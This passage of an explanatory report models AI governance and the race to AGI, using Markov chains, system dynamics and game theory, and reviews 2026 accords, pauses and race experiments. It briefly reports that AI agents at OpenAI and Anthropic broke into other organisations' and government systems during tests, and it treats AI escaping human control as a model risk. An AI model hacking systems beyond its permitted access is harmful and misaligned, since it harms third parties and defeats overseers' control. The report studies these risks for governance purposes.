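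The 5 percent is an invented number, and there is little historical evidence for a better estimate. Pavel and colleagues compare their leaky treaty to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was in force from 1988 to 2019. A single treaty that lasts 31 years fits a collapse rate of 2 percent a year about as well as one of 5 percent, but an agreement has a 36 percent chance of surviving 50 years at the lower rate and an 8 percent chance at the higher one. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as partial precedents. They add that such cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be very useful well before progress has to stop. AI may also be harder to monitor, since a data centre that can train a dangerous system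 has many harmless uses.

A model with more regimes needs more probabilities. Barnett and Scher sketch a tree of how their regimes might turn into one another. For example, light touch can give way to a national project, which can pivot to a halt if it looks too dangerous. The tree assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, so anyone who turns it into a Markov chain has to add a path to catastrophe from each regime.

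Some of these probabilities would also have to change over time. The threat of sabotage regime lasts only while each country can detect and stop a rival's project faster than the rival can turn it into a decisive advantage. Security at the leading projects also has to keep terrorists out without stopping rival states from getting in. Barnett and Scher think both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. If better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, the regime becomes more likely to collapse, and a model with a constant yearly probability would leave out this increase.

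### Regulation as a response

The modeller can also write an equation for how the strength of regulation responds to events within the model. The 2026 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, produced a system dynamics model of this kind. WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues describe it in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*.

The model has three layers. "Reality" holds the technical and market forces behind AI development, "perception" holds present and expected harms, and "response" holds the politics. More capable AI speeds up further development by providing better research tools and attracting more investment. It also causes harm and is harder to control, which raises public grievance and leads to regulation that slows development. Activists speed up this political response and vested interests obstruct it. Safety research benefits from more capable AI but also has to keep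 up with it.

To see when regulation wins, WillPetillo and colleagues built a smaller model with only a growing capacity and a limiter. They report that growth stops only if the gap between the two turns into new limits faster than capacity accelerates. The simplest equations that fit this description show why. Let $C$ be capability, $L$ the level of capability that regulation can contain, and $G = C - L$ the gap. Capability grows in proportion to the gap at a rate $a$, and regulation responds to the gap at a rate $k$:

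$$\frac{dC}{dt} = aG, \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = kG.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (a - k)\,G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G = G_0\, e^{(a-k)t}.$$

If $k$ is smaller than $a$, the gap grows exponentially and so does capability. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capability grows in a straight line. If $k$ is larger, the gap closes and capability levels off at

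$$C_0 + \frac{G_0}{k/a - 1}.$$

WillPetillo and colleagues report the same three shapes for ratios below, at and above 1. The equations are also consistent with their finding that the other variables change only the timing and the level at which growth stops.

That level can matter as much as the shape. In the full model, capability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is AGI. Suppose capability starts at 0.2 with no regulation, and $a$ is 0.5 a year. If $k$ is 1, capability levels off at 0.4. If $k$ is 0.6, the ratio is still above 1, but capability levels off only at 1.2, after passing the AGI mark at about sixteen years. With these starting values, the ratio has to exceed 1.25 for regulation to stop development before AGI.

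In practice, $k$ depends on the path from an incident to a law, which WillPetillo and colleagues describe as long, with losses and delays at each step. The public has to hear about the incident and care about it, the concern has to become political pressure, and politicians have to act on that pressure. If four steps each pass on 80 percent of the signal, only 41 percent arrives at the end. They therefore think that a modest transparency law could be worth more than it looks if it shortens the government's response to later incidents. A step that amplifies the signal, such as politicians doing more than voters demand, would be better still. If one of the four steps increases the signal by 50 percent instead of reducing it by 20 percent, 77 percent arrives.

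The equations above assume that regulation, once in place, never weakens. If it instead erodes at a rate $\varepsilon$, so that $dL/dt = kG - \varepsilon L$, the equations have an exponentially growing solution for any positive $\varepsilon$. A ratio above 1 then slows capability growth but doesn't stop it, because each bit of erosion reopens the gap and capability advances a little before regulation catches up. With $a = 0.5$, $k = 1$ and erosion of 2 percent a year, capability eventually grows by about 1.9 percent a year, and it passes the AGI mark after about 53 years instead of levelling off at 0.4.

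Such erosion can happen when governments repeal rules, but also when the rules stay the same. Barnett and Scher note that as dangerous AI needs less computing power, enforcers of a halt must monitor more computers to keep it equally strict. A rule that applies only above a fixed amount of computing power would therefore weaken every year.

Another way to test stability in models of this type is to disturb the system and see whether it returns. In the version without erosion, with $a = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, suppose a change of government suddenly removes 0.1 of the limit. Half of the resulting gap closes within about 1.4 years, so the regime recovers quickly by that measure. But capability has risen by 0.1 in the meantime and doesn't come down again.

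The equations leave out the sudden events that drive many of the written scenarios. The AI Safety Camp model represents incidents as a smooth "incident rate", while the treaty in "The Corked Bottle" depends on a single frightening accident. A Markov chain can represent such an accident more naturally, though its probability would again be a guess. Many of the AI Safety Camp model's assumptions also break down at 1 on the scale, so the model is of little use for studying what regulation could do after AGI arrives.

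WillPetillo and colleagues also checked the model against their own sense of what was plausible, and reconsidered its logic when an outcome seemed implausible. This is a sensible way to find gaps in one's reasoning, but it means that plausible-looking output is no evidence that the model is right. They have not yet varied the parameters systematically to see which results hold, and they present the model mainly as a way to make causal claims explicit. The ratio rule is better supported than the full simulation because anyone can derive it, but the derivation doesn't show whether real politics responds to the gap in this way.

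Other models generate the political arrangement from competition between countries. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race to AGI as a series of games. When Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment or proliferation, the players can cooperate under some conditions to stop the technology from spreading. Another RAND model tracks how advanced competing blocs' AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. Under some conditions the blocs converge towards a balance, and under others the gaps between them grow irreversibly. Whether development ends up centralized could then be an output of the model, whereas Pavel and colleagues took it as a starting point.

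### The regime in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* says the accord is not legally enforceable, although its measures could later become law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text specifies no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

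In Barnett and Scher's terms, the accord is still light touch. A modeller who represents it with fixed parameters might lower the hazard a little, assuming audits catch some failures, but would have no reason to change the pace of development, since audits alone don't limit it. In a Markov chain, the accord would be a state that companies can leave without legal penalty, with some chance each year that Congress turns it into binding law.

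These events do not fit well with a model in which more harm leads to more regulation. In June, apparently in response to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine new models before release. By September, concern about safety had grown, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Yet the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), interprets the accord as a move away from regulation and towards what the president called corporate "self-policing". The June system was also voluntary, so the change is smaller than it sounds, but alarm about AI grew without an obvious increase in federal control.

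A government that relies on voluntary rules may also use coercion at times. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* reports that the US Commerce Department forced a suspension at Anthropic in June 2026. A single setting for "light touch" would obscure occasional interventions like this one, which may affect the hazard more than the text of the accord does.

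The American arrangement may soon change again. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's account of 26 October, the force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission binding powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the models, impose fines, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers give a modeller a reason to assume better compliance in Europe, but withdrawing a model from sale there doesn't stop a company from developing it elsewhere.

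The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI. Talks don't restrict anyone, so they would leave the hazard during a race unchanged, but they might make an agreement more likely. In the worked example above, if talks raised the yearly chance that racing turns into agreement from 10 to 12 percent, total risk over the century would fall from 55 to 52 percent.

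## Why governments and developers keep or abandon restraint

In the last section's Markov chains, agreements collapsed with a fixed probability each year, but the model didn't include the reasons a party might break one, which game theory can explain. In game theory, an agreement to hold back is stable if no party would do better by breaking it while the others keep it. For AI, that depends on how much a party could gain by racing, how badly a catastrophe would hurt it, and whether its own restraint makes a catastrophe less likely.

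### The 2016 racing model

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, each of $n$ teams gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 1$, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival winning safely.

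Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A little extra safety helps a team only if it wins, and with equal teams the chance of that is $1/n$. The extra safety also lowers the chance of winning, at a rate of $1/\mu$, and winning is worth $es$ more than losing. Teams stop adding safety when the two effects balance:

$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{es}{\mu}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{ne}$$

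(or 1, if this comes to more than 1). With $\mu$ and $e$ both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. Extra teams raise the danger because a team that will probably lose has little reason to care how safe its own AI would be, while skimping on safety improves its chance of winning as much as before.

When all teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the next by $\Delta$, the second team could overtake by accepting a safety level just below $s - \Delta$, which is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The leader is therefore secure only if its safety level $s$ is at most $\Delta/e$, which is very low when the lead is narrow. The average lead among $n$ random teams is $\mu/(n+1)$, so for two bitter rivals with $\mu = 1$, this information raises the average chance of disaster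 from 50 to 67 percent, because the teams can see when the race is close.

In this model, disaster and losing to a bitter enemy both score 0. Later models allow catastrophe to score lower than defeat, which gives the players a selfish reason to stop.

### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models a race in which countries such as the United States and China each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and at an accelerated pace that puts less into reducing risk. Exactly one country gets there first and receives $A$, while the other receives $B$ from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability $x$, which is below one half. Acceleration by either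 country reduces both countries' payoffs by $c$, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by $0.5 - x$, so it pays whenever

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If $c$ is larger than the left-hand side, neither country gains by accelerating while the other stays at the baseline. But mutual acceleration is stable for any $c$, because once one country has accelerated, both incur $c$ anyway, and the other would only hurt its own chances by slowing down.

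This is why Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries have a way to coordinate. They don't estimate $A$, $B$, $x$ or $c$, so the algebra cannot show whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma or the more hopeful game.

In this example with invented numbers, two countries each choose to race to AGI or to pause, which here means developing it slowly and safely. The country that gets AGI first gains 100 and the other gains 20. If only one country races, it comes first 80 percent of the time, and the pausing country comes first otherwise. If both race or both pause, each is equally likely to come first. Each country loses 240 in a catastrophe, which cannot happen if both pause. Its probability is $p$ if one races and $1.5p$ if both do, because a second racer adds some danger.

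If both countries pause, each can expect $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 20 = 60$. A country that races while the other pauses can expect $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 20 - 240p = 84 - 240p$. Pausing is therefore the best reply to a pausing rival once $p$ exceeds 10 percent. If the rival races, pausing yields $36 - 240p$ and racing yields $60 - 360p$, so pausing is the best reply only once $p$ exceeds 20 percent.

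| Catastrophe probability if one country races | Rival pauses: pause / race | Rival races: pause / race | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 / 72 | 24 / 42 | Always race |
| 15% | 60 / 48 | 0 / 6 | Copy the rival |
| 25% | 60 / 24 | −24 / −30 | Always pause |

When the danger is between 10 and 20 percent, the same two countries can end up in either of two stable situations. At 15 percent, they get 60 each if they expect restraint from each other and 6 each if they expect a race.

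Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI, so each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If cheating is detected quickly, this threat can deter it even when the potential catastrophe is much smaller. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, both paces bring equal benefits in the meantime, and the prizes and odds are the same as in the example. In the one-off game, $c$ has to exceed 24 to deter a country from accelerating. With the threat in place, a country that cheats keeps its advantage for only one round, and a $c$ of 2.4 is enough. If it can hide its cheating for five rounds, the required $c$ rises to 9.8, and for ten rounds to 15.6.

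### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) looks for conditions under which a state would not gain by ignoring a moratorium on superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium usually argue that any state would. In the paper's model, a Frontrunner and a Laggard each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of escaping control, whereas a pausing state's AI never does. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. If an AI escapes control, both states lose $C$, which can be larger than 1.

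The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on $\sigma$, a measure of technological uncertainty. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by $e^{0.15/\sigma}$, or about 4.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for $C$, which take the following values for states of equal capability.

| Setting | $C$ needed to pause if the rival pauses | $C$ needed to pause even if the rival races |
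|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all ($W = 1$), $\sigma = 0.1$ | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all ($W = 1$), $\sigma = 0.2$ | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize ($W = 0.7$), $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below both thresholds, both states race, in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds, in Trust, each state does what it expects the other to do. Above both, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever it expects the other to do.

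The remaining world, Subversion, arises only when there is a gap between the states. With a gap of 0.2, $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the Laggard would win only 12 percent of the time at equal effort, but 38 percent if it races while the Frontrunner pauses. If $C$ is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races, whatever the other does. So the leading state's willingness to pause doesn't by itself produce a moratorium, and it may give the weaker state its best chance of winning.

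Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent figure on surveys, citing data from over 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. The parameter stands for how much danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing. The survey answers don't measure that, because they concern AI in general.

The same parameter also determines how much speed a racing state gains. With equal states, $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, raising it to 30 percent lowers the threshold for joining a mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.6. But it raises the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 21.3, because the rival now gains much more speed from being more reckless. A more dangerous technology therefore makes a mutual pause easier to keep but harder to start.

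The model also assumes a mild form of moratorium. If both states pause, one of them still wins safely and receives the full prize, with no penalty for the delay. A government would give up much more under a ban that kept superintelligence out of reach for decades.

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition, think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as costly. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, new national AI safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. $C$ is the cost of losing control relative to the value of winning, and a government that becomes more impressed by AI may well raise its estimate of both, so $C$ need not rise.

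### Racing into a shared catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached almost the opposite conclusion, that a larger potential catastrophe does nothing to deter a race already under way. The model comes from the economics of investment, which treats an irreversible project as an option its owner can exercise now or later. When a mistake would be costly and the outcome is uncertain, the usual advice is to wait, but waiting is less attractive when a rival may act first.

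In Tan's model, two states can each deploy an AGI worth $V$ at a cost of $I$. It turns out safe with probability $\pi$, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both states lose $D$. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the follower receives a share $S$ of the value. Their payoffs are

$$\text{Leader: } (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{Follower: } S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

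The expected loss $(1-\pi)D$ appears in both, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better as soon as $V$ exceeds

$$\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

Let $I = 1$, $\pi = 0.8$, $D = 20$ and $S = 0$, so that the winner takes everything. States then deploy once AGI is worth more than 1.25, but the leader can expect to come out ahead only if it is worth more than 6.25, and the two states together only if it is worth more than 11.25. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 6.25 the "suicide region". If $D$ rises to 200, states still deploy at 1.25, but the top of the region rises to 51.25. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state can avoid war by holding back, so the prospect of a worse war deters it more.

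The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one state waits, its rival is certain to deploy, with the same chance of ruin. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with 90 percent probability, and that both states get 0 if neither deploys. The threshold for deploying is then 1.75 when $D$ is 20 and 6.25 when $D$ is 200. Even a small chance that the rival would also hold back makes the size of the catastrophe matter to the decision again.

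Confidence in one's own safety work strengthens the incentive to race. If a state believes its AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, deploying first reduces its expected loss by $0.1 \times 20 = 2$. This is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would go first even if AGI had no economic value. In Tan's model, the people most worried about catastrophe can therefore have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals.

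Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to require whoever deploys to post collateral, which they forfeit if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. Only the leader bears this penalty, so it doesn't cancel. To match the social optimum, the collateral would have to be twice $D$, which Tan concedes is impossible when $D$ is the loss from global ruin, though smaller sums would still deter somewhat. The second is to share the prize. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the follower 44 percent of the value raises the deployment threshold to 11.25. For this to work, the follower would have to believe that a state with a decisive advantage would honour the guarantee.

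### Companies that race each other

Several companies develop most frontier AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote a larger share of it to speed, and an AGI catastrophe becomes more likely. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

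A small example shows how that can be rational. Suppose rushed development has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 200, and a firm that wins safely gains 100. The expected payoff from winning the race is then $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 200 = -20$, and the expected payoff if a rival wins is $-0.4 \times 200 = -80$. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but no single firm can bring that about, and each does better by winning than by letting a rival win. Dziuda gives essentially this explanation in a UChicago Harris article (2026), arguing that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

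Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also improve safety when the number of firms is below the critical number. Above that number, the extra resources intensify the race. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to caution, because its competitors respond by slowing down too.

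Gan's model of three racing companies gives some idea of how much such a commitment might achieve. Gan asks how large a cut in accumulated hazard would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. Under a rule that binds all three, a cut of 0.25 percent is enough, which just offsets the loss from getting the payoff later. A company deciding for itself needs a cut of about 8.3 percent. Counting only a third of the hazard its speed creates adds 0.5 percentage points to the cut it needs, and losing ground in the contest for the commercial prize adds another 7.5.

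| Case | Length of takeoff | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three companies adopts the common rule's pace alone, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. Total risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. When a company slows down slightly, its two rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times the value that each company keeps regardless of who wins, but they speed up if the prize is smaller.

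Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The contest's dominance is therefore partly a result of that choice. The contest also explains less of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule when the danger is lower. Its share is 65 percent when racing carries a 75 percent risk and 44 percent when racing carries a 25 percent risk, averaged over the two orders of removing the contest and the shared hazard.

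In Gan's model, companies that publish every capability finding immediately slow down to the coordinated pace, because no company can get ahead when all of them have the same findings. This is consistent with the 2016 model, where open information was dangerous because teams knew how far their rivals had got and could tell when to speed up. Real companies, though, would publish late and keep some work back, and foreign rivals would read the results too.

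Gan's companies choose a research share once and keep it, so they can't respond if a rival abandons restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is a hazard of catastrophe only while the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race, and safety advances half as fast as capability can. If both firms instead keep level with safety, their profits grow by 5 percent a year with no hazard, so they are better off doing this if racing carries a constant hazard above 5 percent a year.

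In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a race but not lasting joint restraint when the hazard is low, and restraint but not a race when it is high. In between, both are equilibria, much like the middle row of the two-country example. Under restraint, a firm that has pulled ahead stops at a point of its choosing and waits for safety or its rival to catch up, while the firm behind goes at full speed. Running ahead therefore brings only a temporary gain, and the leader is exposed to the hazard it creates. The model has no treaty or regulator. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make restraint easier to sustain, but even safety progress close to the maximum speed of development doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium. If firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deployment, a firm that breaks restraint can build up a larger lead, which makes restraint harder to keep.

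### Why the results differ

Changing one assumption at a time in the two-country example reproduces most of the disagreement.

| Assumption | Pause if the rival pauses, once $p$ exceeds | Pause even if the rival races, once $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 20% |
| The loser gains 60 instead of 20 | 5% | 10% |
| The loser gains nothing | 12.5% | 25% |
| A catastrophe hurts only the country that causes it | 10% | 10% |
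| A second racer adds no danger | 10% | Never |

Both thresholds change in proportion to the size of the prize. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow for a loser who still does fairly well. Nobody has good evidence on the size of the prize, since it depends on how quickly a lead in AI would turn into military or economic dominance and how quickly others could copy the leader.

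Sharing the catastrophe matters for a different reason. A country that bears only the harm from its own accidents can protect itself by stopping, so 10 percent is enough whatever the rival does. When everyone shares the loss, stopping protects a country only by making the catastrophe less likely. In the RAND model, stopping does not reduce the risk once the rival has accelerated, and in Tan's model the rival always deploys. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pausing state might still win and build a safe AI, so stopping alone can be worthwhile. The danger a second racer adds is therefore as important as the severity of the catastrophe, but it gets much less attention.

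Most of these models also give every player the same estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that one country puts $p$ at 15 percent and the other at 5 percent. The country with the lower estimate races whatever the other does. The more worried country knows this and expects 0 from pausing and 6 from racing, so it races too. Persuading one government that AI is dangerous may then have no effect until its rival is also persuaded.

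Verification matters most when the danger is only just large enough to justify a mutual pause. At a $p$ of 15 percent, a country should keep its side of the pause unless it thinks the probability that the other is cheating is above two thirds. At 11 percent, believing that probability to be 18 percent is enough to make it race. Inspections that settle such doubts can preserve an agreement that would otherwise fail. But Tan warns that good monitoring can also set off a sprint near the end, when it reveals to a lagging state that its rival is about to deploy.

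### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This roughly matches the leader's rule in the 2016 model, where the size of a team's lead limits how much safety it can maintain.

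Over the summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some work on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Training would resume only once the company was confident in additional safeguards,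 the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

A simple prisoner's dilemma predicts no such pauses, but they are weaker evidence against it than they seem. Much of the cost of these incidents would fall on the company responsible, through lawsuits, lost customers and investigations, and private costs like these deter companies in every model above. Short pauses also barely reduce a company's chance of winning the prize. With Gan's numbers, that chance falls from 33.3 to about 32.6 percent if the company arrives two weeks late, and to 17 percent if it arrives a year late. A company's willingness to stop for weeks after an accident is therefore little evidence that it would stop for a year because of a danger that everyone shares.

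*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September, discusses longer restraint. It calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI progress.

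Companies that wanted to pause only if others did would behave in this way, accepting evaluators on their own, since evaluators slow them only a little and make cheating easier to detect, while waiting for others before slowing down. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a rule that bound everyone, as Bueno de Mesquita points out in the UChicago Harris article. Some critics suspect a simpler motive, that companies want intervention because it would protect the leading firms and their profits. A company could easily make a public endorsement for any of these reasons, so endorsements don't show which explanation is right.

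Developers also did not fully agree on the need to slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had held back a model over safety and security concerns. In the two-country example, if one country thinks the danger is small, a worried competitor's best reply is to race unless it puts the danger above 20 percent.

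## AI races played by people and by language models

The players in the last section's equations always find their best reply, but real people may not. A long-run model needs some rule for how its players behave, and researchers have looked for such rules by having people play artificial AI races. More recently, they have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same races.

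### People in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished the experiment. Each player ran one of two companies racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A Safe move took a company forward 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Players earned 1 point each for the round if both chose Safe, and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

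From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of stopping after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if every move was Unsafe. Where the maximum was 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

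Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and players with a greater taste for gambling, measured beforehand with a choice of lotteries, to choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time.

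The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This modest difference is hard to interpret because South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. It is also not statistically significant in a regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.3 times as high. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This estimate is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$), and it is not significant ($p = 0.113$) if the regression leaves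 out the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, so being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play.

So the title is stronger than the data support. Fernández Domingos and Han say that they looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, and that the patterns are associations, not proof of cause. The influence of the rival's last move is also less certain than it first appears. The estimate is about half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance in the type of regression they had registered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others.

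Even at full size, this influence would fade quickly. Suppose a player plays Unsafe 45 percent of the time after the rival plays Safe. With odds 2.3 times as high after the rival plays Unsafe, the player would then play Unsafe 65 percent of the time. If both players behave this way, one extra Unsafe move raises the rival's chance of playing Unsafe by 20 percentage points in the next round, which raises the first player's chance by only 4 points in the round after that. A long-run model in which one reckless act starts a permanent race therefore needs a much stronger reaction than these players showed, or another mechanism that keeps the race going.

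### Which strategies spread

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more points spread through a population because others copy them. It has four strategies:

- *Always Safe* and *Always Unsafe* never change their move.
- *Conditionally Safe* starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

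Occasionally, a member of the population switches to a random strategy. When copying depends strongly on earnings, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 percent, and Conditionally Safe at 90 percent.

Always Safe never dominates because a rival can exploit it at little risk. In a nine-round race against an Always Safe player, someone who plays Unsafe once and Safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99 points, compared with 59 each for two Always Safe players.

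Conditionally Safe does well at high risk because losing to an Always Unsafe player spares it from any setback. It stays half a step behind for the whole race and keeps 16.6 points, while a second Always Unsafe player in its place would tie and expect only 6.8. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, tying would be worth 27.2 points, so staying behind would no longer give the higher score.

Losing players are safe only because a setback harms the winner alone. In a race to AGI, the leader's accident could also harm companies that fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that real safety failures often harm others, but defend keeping the risk private as a way to isolate each player's own incentives.

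The model also fits the players less well than its neat sequence of strategies suggests. If copying closely follows earnings, the model predicts Unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 percent in the three groups. To get near the real players, Fernández Domingos and Han had to weaken that link so much that a player comparing two strategies has only a 60 percent chance of adopting the one that earns 40 points more. The population then contains a broad mix of strategies. An even mix of all four would play Unsafe half the time, whatever the risk, so coming close to 56 percent is weak evidence for the model.

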